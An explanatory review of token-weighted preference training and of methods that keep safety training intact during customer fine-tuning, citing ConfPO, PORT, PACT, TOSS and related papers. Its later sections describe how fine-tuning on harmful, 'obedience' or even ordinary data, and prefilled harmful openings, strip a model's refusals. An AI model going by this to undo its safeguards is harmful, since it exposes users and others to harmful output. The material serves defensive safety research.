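A preference label applies to a whole response, so a developer who wants to weight tokens in preference training has to estimate which ones made the response better or worse. DPO makes no such estimate. For each pair, its loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\sum_t \log\frac{p(y^+_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+_t)} - \beta\sum_t \log\frac{p(y^-_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-_t)}$$

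Here $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ the rejected one, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, usually a copy of the model from before preference training. Each probability depends on the prompt and the preceding tokens. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, turns the margin $m$ into a number between 0 and 1. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference.

Raising the log-probability of any preferred token lowers the loss at a rate of $\beta\sigma(-m)$, and raising that of any rejected token increases the loss at the same rate. The rate is the same for every token in the pair. When training starts, $m$ is 0, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the rate is 0.05.

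Suppose a user asks how many legs a spider has. The preferred answer is "Spiders have eight legs and spin silk", and the rejected one is "Spiders have six legs and spin silk". The gradients for "Spiders have" cancel. At the next position, the preceding text is still the same in both answers, so the difference in log-probability is just the difference between two logits:

$$\log p(\text{eight}) - \log p(\text{six}) = z_{\text{eight}} - z_{\text{six}}$$

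DPO therefore pushes "eight" up and "six" down by equal amounts, however likely the model thought either was.

The words "legs and spin silk" are correct in both answers, but DPO makes them more likely after "eight" and less likely after "six". These two effects mostly cancel because the preceding text is so similar. They cancel much less if the rejected answer is "Spiders spin silk and have six legs". DPO then lowers the probability of "spin silk" directly after "Spiders", where the preferred answer has no matching words.

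The loss depends only on each answer's total log-probability. If the rejected answer's total falls by 1 at the start of training, the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.644, whether the fall comes from "six" or from "silk". The loss can even drop while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls faster. Dutulescu and colleagues cite several studies that observed this during DPO training.

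### Training on low-confidence tokens

*ConfPO* (ICML 2025) trains only on tokens to which the model gives a fairly low probability. The paper reports a long tail of large gradients based on samples of only ten sentences, but one would expect this pattern because most tokens in fluent text are likely.

The researchers then compared training on all tokens, on only the tokens with probabilities below the response's average, and on only those above it. They used SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. SimPO compares the responses' average log-probabilities per token and requires the preferred response to lead by a set margin. All three versions learned to tell preferred from rejected responses in the training data.

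They also tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, where a version of GPT-4 judges whether each answer to 805 requests is better than a reference model's. Training on the confident tokens gave no improvement, and sometimes made the model worse, even though those tokens contain enough information to separate the training pairs. Training on the low-confidence tokens beat training on all tokens.

ConfPO uses the same threshold, keeping a token if its probability is no higher than the average for its response. In the refusal "I can't help with that.", the average is 0.73, so the rule keeps "I" and "can't" and drops the rest. ConfPO recalculates the averages as the model learns, and the share of tokens it selected rose from about 40% at the start of training to 45% (Mistral) or 49% (Llama) by the end.

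The table gives win rates in percent. Arena-Hard is a similar benchmark with 500 problem-solving requests. The "base" models had only supervised training on conversations before this stage, while the "instruct" models are the developers' own assistants.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length: SimPO | ConfPO | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted: SimPO | ConfPO | Arena-Hard: SimPO | ConfPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
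| Mistral 7B, base | 27.1 | 28.9 | 23.4 | 26.7 | 13.8 | 16.9 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 37.0 | 39.1 | 37.3 | 38.4 | 21.0 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 27.0 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 32.7 | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 48.8 | 49.1 | 44.4 | 45.0 | 32.6 | 32.8 |

ConfPO did better in every comparison, though often only slightly. The largest gain, 7.0 points for the Llama base model, came with answers that were 52% longer, and it shrinks to 1.3 points when adjusted for length. AlpacaEval win rates have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so chance could explain several of the smaller gains. On Arena-Hard, the paper gives the same 95% interval, 15.1 to 18.0, for all four ConfPO models, but three of the scores lie outside it, so the intervals can't be used to judge the gains.

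Tuning may also have helped ConfPO. The researchers searched 18 combinations of its two main settings, but ran SimPO with the settings from the original SimPO paper.

The comparison with random tokens is stronger evidence that the choice of tokens mattered. Training on the same share of tokens chosen at random lowered the length-adjusted win rate to 23.3% for the Mistral base model and 24.0% for the Llama one, below the results for training on all tokens. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, by contrast, a random fifth had done about as well as the full set. The same selection rule also improved DPO, raising the two models' length-adjusted win rates from 18.1% to 23.3% and from 25.4% to 29.4%.

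The rule drops mistakes that the model is confident in. Suppose the model gives the wrong token "six" a probability of 0.98 and the correct token "eight" 0.01. ConfPO keeps "eight" in the preferred answer and drops "six" from the rejected one. Dropping "six" does little harm here, because raising the probability of "eight" mostly lowers that of "six". But if the mistake comes after the two answers have diverged, no token in the preferred answer follows the same text, so the model gets no direct correction.

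The paper also argues that ConfPO reduces over-optimisation, in which a model keeps improving on the training objective while its answers get worse. The researchers trained both base models with many settings and plotted alignment against KL divergence from the starting model. ConfPO's curve was higher than SimPO's, so a similar amount of change produced better-rated answers. The researchers suggest that skipping uninformative tokens avoids pointless changes. However, training on some tokens also changes predictions for others, so testing this explanation would require measuring how far the skipped tokens' predictions moved.

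### Training on the first half of a response

The tokens ConfPO selects are spread almost evenly across a response. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, argue instead that the signal is often concentrated near the beginning. They cut off the responses in several preference datasets at various points, then used what remained to train DPO models and reward models, which learn from preference pairs to score a response. Training on the first half of each response, or less, worked about as well as training on full responses, and sometimes better. For example, a reward model trained on a shortened version of Skywork, a dataset of about 80,000 pairs, beat one trained on the full responses.

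These results resemble the early concentration in safety training, but they don't show that people judge answers by their openings, because the way developers build preference datasets could produce the same pattern. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers built UltraFeedback, the source of much of the data in this field. GPT-4 graded four answers to each request, each from a different language model. The dataset's creators used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three.

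If one of the four models usually writes better answers, its typical opening helps to predict the label. A reward model could learn to recognise that opening even if GPT-4 marked the other answer down for a mistake in its last sentence. Both answers in the spider pair start with the same two words, so truncating them there would remove all information about which is better. Training on truncated text can work well on average only if few pairs depend on a late difference.

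One could distinguish the two explanations by joining the opening of each preferred answer to the ending of the rejected one, and vice versa, then asking people to choose again. If they chose the answers with the originally preferred endings, truncated training would miss part of what they care about. Qi, Qiu and colleagues themselves warn that methods which align mainly the first tokens may not match people's real preferences.

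Qi and colleagues' result is compatible with ConfPO's, because a response can contain the same information in more than one place. Both the opening of an answer and the unlikely tokens throughout it may reveal its quality. Each experiment shows that the selected tokens are enough for a given test, but the other tokens may also contain useful information.

### Pivotal tokens

Pivotal token search directly tests whether a token changed the outcome, which neither its position nor its probability shows. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, December 2024) introduced the method as a way to make some of the DPO pairs for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft.

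The method needs a question whose answer a program can check. The model writes many continuations from some point in a response, and the share that reach the right answer estimates its chance of success from there. The model then repeats the process with the next token added, which gives a second estimate. If the two estimates differ by 0.2 or more, the added token is pivotal. Developers can then build a DPO pair whose prompt is the question plus the response up to that token. The preferred response is a single token that raises the chance of success, and the rejected response is a single token that lowers it.

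Suppose that after "Spiders have" the model finishes correctly 60% of the time. Adding "eight" raises that to 100%, a change of +0.4, while adding "six" lowers it to 0%, a change of −0.6. A pair made from these two tokens has only one term in each of DPO's sums, so the loss doesn't reward or penalize any other words.

This change in the chance of success is Young's innovation with success in place of harm. If $h$ is the chance of success before the token, $h_y$ the chance after it, and $h_{\text{other}}$ the average chance after any other token, then

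$$h_y - h = (1-p_y)(h_y - h_{\text{other}})$$

Chances lie between 0 and 1, so the change can't exceed $1-p_y$. A pivotal token can therefore have a probability of at most 0.8, if the same model supplies the probabilities and the continuations. It can still be a likely token, such as "eight", which has a probability of 0.6. In a response whose average probability is 0.8 or higher, ConfPO's rule would keep every pivotal token. It would also keep many unlikely tokens that make no difference, such as "arachnids" in place of "spiders".

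The search takes a lot of compute. Sampling 50 continuations at each position of a 300-token response requires 15,000 continuations. A search can skip any stretch where the chance of success is about the same at both ends, but it may then miss changes within the stretch that cancel out. The estimates are also noisy. With 50 continuations per position and a chance of success near 0.5, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of 0.10, so some apparent changes of 0.2 will be due to sampling noise.

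For refusals and values, a judge would have to replace the answer check. The judge's errors would then determine which tokens looked pivotal.

### Attention as a judge

Huang, Li and colleagues look for the important tokens without generating continuations. In AttentionPO, they show the model both responses and ask it to name the better one with a single letter. They then record the last layer's attention weights from that letter to every response token. They repeat this with the responses in reverse order and average the results to reduce order bias. Finally, they multiply each token's term in DPO's sum by its weight, scaled so that the average weight in a response is 1.

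Transformers often give the first token a lot of attention, whatever it is. In one of the two models, it received 12.55% of the total, so the researchers reset its weight to the average. Among common tokens, "Yes", "No", "True" and "False" were among those with the highest weights. This makes sense when the word answers a yes-or-no question, but elsewhere it might only resemble a verdict. Attention alone doesn't show that a token affected the judgement. One could test that by replacing the token and checking whether the model still chose the same response.

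The table compares models trained from two versions of Llama 3 8B. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10, and the other figures are win rates in percent.

| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | DPO | 22.88 | 6.54 | 38.54 |
| Supervised training only | SimPO | 32.26 | 6.13 | 47.01 |
| Supervised training only | AttentionPO | 21.55 | 6.52 | 49.72 |
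| Developer's assistant | DPO | 49.02 | 6.73 | 53.98 |
| Developer's assistant | SimPO | 56.79 | 6.51 | 54.94 |
| Developer's assistant | AttentionPO | 60.77 | 7.19 | 52.06 |

AttentionPO had the best average rank among the methods for both starting models, but it scored below DPO on AlpacaEval for one model and on Arena-Hard for the other.

Exact weights for single tokens may not be necessary. In another experiment, the researchers asked the assistant model to divide each response into parts and rate their importance from 1 to 5. Only about a sixth of the training examples had usable ratings, so they trained on those for five passes instead of one. The trained model scored 61.41% on Arena-Hard, well above AttentionPO, and 57.95% on AlpacaEval, somewhat below it.

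### Protecting useful words and resisting wrong labels

*GAW-PO*, which penalises rejected tokens less when their gradients agree with preferred text, also roughly halves the total penalty. The smaller penalty alone could explain its stability when $\beta$ is small, so Dutulescu and colleagues trained some models with the same weight, 0.489, for every rejected token, and others with random weights between 0 and 1.

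With $\beta = 0.002$, *GAW-PO* averaged 47.82% on the same 11 benchmarks as before. Equal weights averaged 45.73% and random weights 44.46%, while the model trained with ordinary DPO lost almost all its ability. A smaller penalty therefore accounts for much of the stability, and choosing the right tokens adds about two points over equal weights. More than half of that gain comes from one coding benchmark, HumanEval+, where *GAW-PO* scored 75.35% and equal weights 62.40%. Without HumanEval+, the lead is about one point.

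These controls are better evidence than *GAW-PO*'s 0.97-point lead over DPO in the main comparison, where *GAW-PO* used five times DPO's learning rate. That lead can't be attributed to the weights alone. The $\beta$ experiments used the same learning rate for both methods.

Examples suggest that the weights depend on context. One request was for a data array and no other text. The rejected answer put a formatting marker before the array, and the marker received a high weight. It received a low weight in an answer to a request without that instruction. In a chemistry answer, "acid" had a low weight where it was correct and a high one where it was wrong. Calculating the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, but developers can reuse the weights in later runs on the same data.

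Wrong labels create a different problem. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, consider pairs in which someone has marked the worse response as the better one. In theory, they find that token weights should be proportional to

$$e^{-\lambda\,\eta\,G_t}$$

where $\eta$ is the chance that the label is wrong, $G_t$ is the size of the gradient at position $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The chance of a wrong label is the same throughout a pair, so within a pair this formula gives less weight to positions with larger gradients. ConfPO does the reverse. Both can make sense, because a surprising token may teach the model a lot when the label is right and do the most damage when it is wrong.

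Calculating all those gradients would be slow, so *PORT* ranks every token in a batch by its probability. At each position it compares the percentile of the rejected token, $F^-$, with that of the preferred one, $F^+$, and sets the weight to

$$w_t = \gamma\,e^{-\rho(F^-_t - F^+_t)}$$

The paper's overview diagram has a plus sign in the exponent, but the minus sign fits its theory. Across 8,752 tokens, the difference in percentiles correlated at 0.45 with the gradient measure, so it explains only about a fifth of the variation. Tokens at the same position may also be unrelated when the two answers use different wording.

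With the paper's settings, $\rho = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 1.5$, the weights must lie between 1.11 and 2.02, so every token counts more than in ordinary DPO. Giving every token a weight of 1.5 would be the same as multiplying $\beta$ by 1.5, so part of *PORT*'s advantage could come from a larger effective $\beta$.

The researchers tested *PORT* on AlpacaFarm, a set of general requests, after reversing 30% of the preference labels. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, *PORT* had a win rate of 67.6%, compared with 56.8% for DPO. With Qwen3-4B, the win rates were 53.6% for *PORT* and 46.3% for DPO. SamS, which filters out whole pairs, did about as well as *PORT* on Qwen3-4B, at 53.8%.

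### A token's later influence

A token affects training both through its own loss and as context for later tokens. *AlphaToken* (Liu, Wu and Du, 2026) tries to measure both effects. A token's immediate value compares the gradient from its own loss with the gradient on 32 held-out examples. Its downstream value makes the same comparison for the gradients that later tokens send back through it, approximated using attention weights. The method also scores how well training on each token would preserve the original model's abilities, then keeps the half of the tokens with the highest combined scores.

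In one coding explanation, task words such as "stones" and "weight" had high immediate scores, while words that organise the reasoning, such as "iterate" and "backwards", had high downstream scores. In supervised training on code with Gemma-3-4B, a combined measure of coding and general ability reached 54.72 with immediate values alone, 52.94 with downstream values alone and 56.21 with both, so the two values contribute different information. A token's two values could also have opposite signs, so that its own loss helps while its effect on later tokens does harm, but these results don't measure how often that happens.

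The paper shows a conflict between learning preferences and keeping existing abilities. In preference training on Gemma-3-4B, selecting tokens only for the new task raised the average chat win rate from 29.63% to 31.06% but lowered average accuracy on four general tests from 44.42% to 42.73%. Selecting tokens only to preserve existing abilities reduced the win rate to 23.40%.

Liu and colleagues also ran ConfPO under the same conditions. The table gives win rates averaged over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

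| Model | DPO | ConfPO | AlphaToken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.13 | 15.07 | 17.62 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 20.94 | 26.68 | 29.63 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 32.11 | 33.82 | 36.68 |

The gains over ConfPO are several times the standard deviation between runs, which is about 0.3 points. But AlphaToken took 7.72 hours for one pass through the data with the smallest model, compared with 5.58 for ConfPO. The 32 held-out examples come from the same preference dataset, so AlphaToken favours tokens that help the model learn that dataset's labels, including any bias in them.

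### What chat benchmarks measure

AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard use a language model to rate another model's answers to ordinary requests. Following instructions and writing useful answers are part of what developers mean by alignment, but a high win rate doesn't show that a model refuses harmful requests, admits uncertainty or keeps to its values under pressure.

The judge may also have the same biases as the training data. GPT-4 graded the responses in UltraFeedback, and versions of GPT-4 judged many of the models trained on them. A method could therefore score higher by teaching a model to write what GPT-4 rates highly, whether or not people agree. For example, GPT-4 is known to favor longer answers. In *ConfPO*'s comparisons, the Mistral assistant had an unadjusted win rate of 38.0% when trained with a method called CPO and 37.3% with SimPO, but the CPO answers were 41% longer.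 After adjustment for length, the win rates were 29.8% for CPO and 37.0% for SimPO.

*PORT* has the most direct safety result among these methods. Zhu and colleagues trained models on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's preference data with 30% of the labels reversed. An automated safety classifier rated 55% of responses safe after *PORT*, compared with 42% after DPO and 53% after SamS. With 40% of labels reversed, the figures were 53%, 38% and 46%. Refusing more often can also raise a model's safety rate, so a fuller test would count refusals of harmless requests too.

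## Keeping safety training intact during later fine-tuning

Many AI companies let customers fine-tune a safety-trained model on their own data. This can weaken the model's refusals even if none of the data is harmful. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, started with models that refused almost every harmful request. After training on 100 ordinary examples, the models gave harmful responses to up to 85.7% of such requests.

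The damage varies a lot between models and datasets. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on three harmless tasks, its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 23.4% with chat summaries and to 15.4% with database queries, but only to 3.3% with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A safety-trained Gemma model gave harmful responses less than 3% of the time after training on any of the three. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), however, training on GSM8K substantially weakened the refusals of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

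The first few tokens may explain part of the damage. Llama-2-7B-Chat tends to begin harmless answers with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in the summary and database sets go straight to the content. The model therefore assigns low probability to their first tokens, which produces large gradients that may also disturb its predictions for the start of a refusal. In one run of more than 600 updates on chat summaries, the rate of harmful responses was 22.1% after ten updates and 25.5% at the end.

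A company could filter the uploaded data, but *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out that filtering misses examples that aren't overtly harmful but still shift the model. Guo and colleagues also found that random examples did about as much damage as examples chosen for gradients that conflicted strongly, or only weakly, with safety, so there may be no small set of bad examples to remove. If refusals depend mostly on a few tokens, though, a company could protect those tokens instead, and several groups have tested whether that is enough.

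### Examples that begin badly and recover

Qi and colleagues' first remedy strengthens the model before the customer's data arrive. Each training example combines a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model reads the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer as context, and the loss covers only the refusal that follows. For the request about the neighbour's email, such an example might read "Sure, first find out which I can't help with that." The loss is the average of

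$$-\alpha \log p(r \mid x, h_{\le k}) \;-\; (1-\alpha)\log p(y' \mid x')$$

The second term uses harmless requests $x'$ with the original model's own answers $y'$, to keep the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and used 256 harmful requests. $k$ was 0 half the time and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100. Young's recovery penalty has the same aim as the harmful-request examples, but it rewards particular tokens instead of training whole refusals.

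The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content when given the start of a harmful answer. Each row is a separate training run with a different upper limit on $k$.

| Longest harmful opening in training | 5 tokens supplied | 10 | 20 | 40 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery examples | 42.1 | 51.5 | 56.1 | 57.0 | 47.9 |
| 5 tokens | 3.0 | 8.8 | 30.6 | 41.8 | 40.0 |
| 25 tokens | 0.9 | 2.1 | 6.4 | 15.2 | 22.7 |
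| 100 tokens | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 6.7 |

Training on five-token openings gave little protection by the fortieth token, so a few short examples don't teach the model a general habit of recovering. Training on openings of up to 100 tokens still protected the model at 160 tokens. It also made the model more resistant to several other attacks, but slightly lowered the quality of its ordinary answers, with its AlpacaEval win rate falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

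Recovery examples also gave some protection against later fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on chat summaries, the rate of harmful responses was 2.1% with recovery examples and 23.4% without them. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, the rates were 55.2% with them and 88.9% without. The deeper safety training therefore held up well when the later data was harmless, but poorly against a customer who wants to remove it.

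### Restraining change at the first positions

The second remedy changes the loss during the customer's fine-tuning:

$$L = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{p(y_t)}{p_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{aligned}}$ is the prediction of the safety-trained model before the customer's data change it. The gradient is the ordinary supervised gradient multiplied by a token weight:

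$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + \bigl(p(y_t)/p_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)\bigr)^{\beta_t}}$$

The weight is 1 at the start of training and falls as the token becomes more likely than it was in the original model. A larger $\beta_t$ makes it fall faster. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Once training has made a token ten times as likely, its weight is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four, and 0.89 after that. The first five tokens therefore change slowly, while the model can still learn the rest of the response.

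Because every weight starts at 1, the first few updates are the same as in ordinary training and could break the refusals. Qi and colleagues therefore added a warm-up that gradually increases the size of the updates over the first ten steps. They also tested the objective and the warm-up separately. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The "obedience" data train the model to adopt the identity of an agent that obeys every request.

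| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, warm-up | New loss | New loss, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Obedience | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |
| Chat summaries | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

On harmless data, the warm-up alone gave almost all the protection, but on harmful data the new loss was essential. The harmless-data result supports the idea that large early updates cause much of the damage. It also means a company worried only about harmless data may not need to treat any token specially.

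Restraining every position equally tests whether the focus on the opening matters. With $\beta = 2$ throughout, only 0.5% of responses were harmful after training on harmful answers, but accuracy after training on school mathematics fell to 2.1%. With $\beta = 0.5$ throughout, the figures were 7.2% and 34.8%. The version that concentrates on the first five tokens did better than $\beta = 0.5$ on both measures, at 4.6% and 37.4%, though ordinary training reached 41.7% in mathematics. The focus on the opening helps, but a moderate restraint on all tokens came fairly close on these two measures.

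The method did less well in another group's tests. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) applied it to Llama-3.2-1B. When all the training data were harmful, 35.8% of the model's responses to HEx-PHI were safe, compared with 4.9% after ordinary training. When the data were mostly school mathematics, with some harmful and safe examples mixed in, the model solved 8.0% of mathematics problems, compared with 35.0% after ordinary training on the same mixture.

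### Protecting a list of words

Position is only a rough guide to which tokens express a refusal. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, protect particular tokens wherever they might appear. Their method, PACT, starts from a safety-trained model's responses to harmful requests. At each position, it compares the probability that this model gives to every token $v$ in the vocabulary with the probability from the base model:

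$$d(v) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,p_{\text{aligned}}(v) - p_{\text{base}}(v)\,\bigr]$$

The 50 tokens with the highest average values across all positions in all responses become the "safety tokens". For Qwen2.5-7B, the first ten were "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". The comma is probably on the list because averaging over every position favours common tokens.

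To test whether these tokens affect safety, Wang and colleagues changed the tokens' logits while the base model was generating text. Adding 5 to each logit cut harmful responses from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for random tokens gave a rate of 35.0%. An increase of 5 makes a token about 148 times as likely relative to tokens off the list. Such a large boost may produce text that doesn't answer the request, which a safety judge could count as safe. Banning the 50 tokens raised the rate only to 41.5%, so the model responded safely without them in most cases.

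During the customer's fine-tuning, PACT adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. At every position in the response, the penalty is

$$3\sum_{v \in S} \tilde p_{\text{ref}}(v)\,\log\frac{\tilde p_{\text{ref}}(v)}{\tilde p(v)}, \qquad \tilde p_{\text{ref}}(v) \propto d(v)\,p_{\text{ref}}(v)$$

where $S$ is the set of safety tokens and $\tilde p$ is the prediction of the model in training, restricted to that set. This is a KL divergence that mostly ignores the rest of the vocabulary, so the model can still learn the customer's task. The factor $d(v)$ tilts the target towards the tokens that safety training had favoured most. A model trained with PACT can therefore end up refusing more readily than the original. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 9.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark, before fine-tuning and to none afterwards.

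Harmful training examples are a problem for any penalty of this kind because the safety-trained model predicts from the same harmful text as the model in training, and its predictions become less safe after a harmful opening. PACT therefore mixes in a second set of predictions, which the safety-trained model makes without the user's request in its input. The second set's share of the mix is between 0.27 and 0.73. It is larger when the model in training spreads its probability over more of the safety tokens, and it fades later in the response.

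The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on 4,500 examples of a task and 500 harmful examples. Harmful responses are shown as a percentage on HarmBench, where the model scored 7.0% before this training. "Position" is Qi and colleagues' objective.

| Task | Ordinary: accuracy | Harmful | Position: accuracy | Harmful | PACT: accuracy | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 81.7 | 94.5 | 56.0 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 29.5 |
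| Sentiment of reviews | 95.9 | 95.0 | 92.3 | 45.5 | 92.8 | 20.5 |
| Topics of news stories | 89.9 | 95.0 | 89.3 | 45.5 | 89.1 | 13.5 |

PACT was safer than position-based restraint on all three tasks. In mathematics, position-based restraint kept the model from improving on the 56.6% it had scored before fine-tuning. Even with PACT, the model gave two to four times as many harmful responses as it had before fine-tuning.

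Much of the improvement comes from changes other than restricting the penalty to a few tokens. On the news task, 73.0% of responses were harmful with a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary, and 69.0% were harmful when the penalty covered only the 50 safety tokens. Weighting those tokens by $d(v)$ lowered the rate to 51.5%, and adding the predictions made without the request lowered it to 10.5%. The experiments didn't combine those predictions with a whole-vocabulary penalty, so we can't tell from them whether the short list is necessary. Lists of up to 1,600 tokens gave fairly similar safety.

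*Guardrails in Logit Space* (Bach and Tran, 2026) protects even fewer words, penalising the squared change in the logits of refusal words such as "I" and "cannot". When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on ordinary instruction data, protecting "I" alone reduced its harmful responses from 23.7% to 2.9%. When it was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, the same protection reduced them from 62.3% to zero. But protecting randomly chosen tokens also made the model safer, and Bach and Tran are unsure why. Perhaps holding any part of the prediction near its original value limits how much the whole model can change. This could also explain part of PACT's effect, because Wang and colleagues used random tokens as a control for text generation but not for training.

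A short list of tokens can also help add safety. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) selects 50 tokens with a different method and lets the student learn from an always-refusing teacher only on those tokens. Using 100 harmful requests, this reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average rate of harmful responses on seven benchmarks from 4.6% to 1.5%, with no loss of general ability. Llama-3-8B's rate fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%.

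### Dropping tokens by a learned score

Neither position limits nor word lists account for the content of the customer's text. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TOSS, a method that scores every token in the data and masks the ones most closely tied to harmful text. The paper's main dataset mixes 90,000 general examples from the SlimOrca collection with 22,000 harmful ones.

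In the first attempt, masking the first five tokens of every response made the model safer than ordinary fine-tuning did, but worsened its answers to SlimOrca test questions. Many useful answers start immediately. For example, one training answer to a multiple-choice question begins "D: advise people about", so the mask removes the letter that answers the question.

Li and colleagues also measured whether fine-tuning had moved each prediction away from the original safe model and towards a deliberately harmful one. The shift was strongest at the first few tokens, consistent with earlier measurements of safety training. But it also appeared in the middle and near the end of responses, both at words such as "crime" and at words that look harmless, so a mask on the opening would miss these later shifts.

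TOSS uses two reference models, both trained from the original safe model. One learns from harmful answers and the other from a small sample of useful ones. A token's score is the difference between its losses under the two models:

$$s_t = \log\frac{p_{\text{harmful}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{useful}}(y_t)}$$

If the harmful model gives a token a probability of 0.40 and the useful model gives it 0.05, its score is 2.08. If the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.70, its score is −0.85. Rho-1's excess loss has the same form, but Rho-1 keeps the highest-scoring tokens, while TOSS ranks all the tokens in the dataset together and masks the top 10%.

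GPT-4o compared each model's responses with those of a model trained on all the data, so 50% means no improvement. SEAL is an earlier method that drops whole examples. TOSS-Pro adds the examples with the highest-scoring tokens to the harmful model's training data, then rescores the tokens.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: Anthropic safety test | HEx-PHI | SlimOrca | Llama-2-7B: Anthropic safety test | HEx-PHI | SlimOrca |
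|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% of tokens masked | 52.5 | 65.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| SEAL | 58.2 | 68.8 | 57.4 | 58.6 | 50.3 | 52.5 |
| TOSS | 88.8 | 87.5 | 68.4 | 83.2 | 69.9 | 57.3 |
| TOSS-Pro | 88.9 | 93.8 | 68.9 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 60.7 |

TOSS beat the random mask by more than 20 points on HEx-PHI with both models, which shows that its gains come from choosing the right tokens. SEAL beat the random mask by only 3.8 and 1.1 points on the same benchmark.

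The comparison with SEAL gave TOSS an advantage. Every method dropped 10% of the data, but about 20% of the examples were harmful, so SEAL, which drops whole examples, had to leave at least half of the harmful ones in. TOSS drops individual tokens, so it could spread its 10% over many more harmful examples. However, TOSS stayed ahead when Li and colleagues tried other percentages. It also did much better than a version that averaged the same scores over each example and dropped whole examples.

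Both reference models matter for selecting tokens. Using only the harmful model made the fine-tuned model safer but much less useful, because the mask also removed tokens that the task needed. Using only the useful model gave better answers but didn't improve safety. Masking 10% of each response separately produced a much less safe model than ranking all tokens together, because harmful responses contain many more high-scoring tokens than harmless ones.

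TOSS depends on a good harmful reference model. For Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues trained this reference on 1,300, 1,000 or 500 examples. TOSS's win rate on HEx-PHI was about 70% with 1,300 examples, about 56% with 1,000 and about 44% with 500, which was worse than no defence. Two rounds of TOSS-Pro raised the win rate to about 74% in all three cases.

Win rates also don't measure how unsafe a model still is, because they compare it with a model that had lost most of its safety. In another test, Li and colleagues left privacy violations out of the harmful model's training and then included them in the customer's data. The model trained with TOSS won 90.8% of comparisons on HEx-PHI, but 53.0% of its responses contained no refusal phrase, compared with 87.6% after ordinary training. Some of these responses may have been safe, since models trained with TOSS sometimes decline in unusual words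 that a keyword search would miss, but the defence was still far from complete.

### Comparing the defences

The three approaches differ in what the company must supply. Qi and colleagues' objective needs only the original model's predictions. PACT also needs a base model and a set of harmful requests to build its list. TOSS needs harmful answers to train one of its reference models, but the company can reuse the resulting mask of selected tokens for other models with the same tokenizer. A mask made for Llama-3-8B also worked on two smaller Llama models, though the gains were smaller.

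These methods would also treat a harmful training answer differently. If the answer to the email request begins "Sure, first find out which", position-based restraint makes the model learn those words more slowly but lets it learn most of what follows. PACT limits changes in the model's preference for words such as "I" and "cannot" throughout the answer, but its word list may not cover refusals that are phrased differently or written in another language. TOSS can mask harmful details anywhere in the answer if its reference models detect them.

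*Shape it Up!* uses another learned score, which comes from a guard model, a classifier of safe and unsafe text. The guard model estimates the probability that the response so far is safe, which resembles one minus Young's expected harm. The model being fine-tuned learns normally from text with a high score, while a KL penalty keeps it close to the original model on text with a low score. After training on harmful data alone, 72.1% of Llama-3.2-1B's responses to HEx-PHI were safe, compared with 56.4% when the guard model was used to remove whole examples instead. The gap was much smaller with mostly mathematical data and some safe examples, at 86.1% and 83.3%, so scoring tokens helps most when a large share of the data is harmful.

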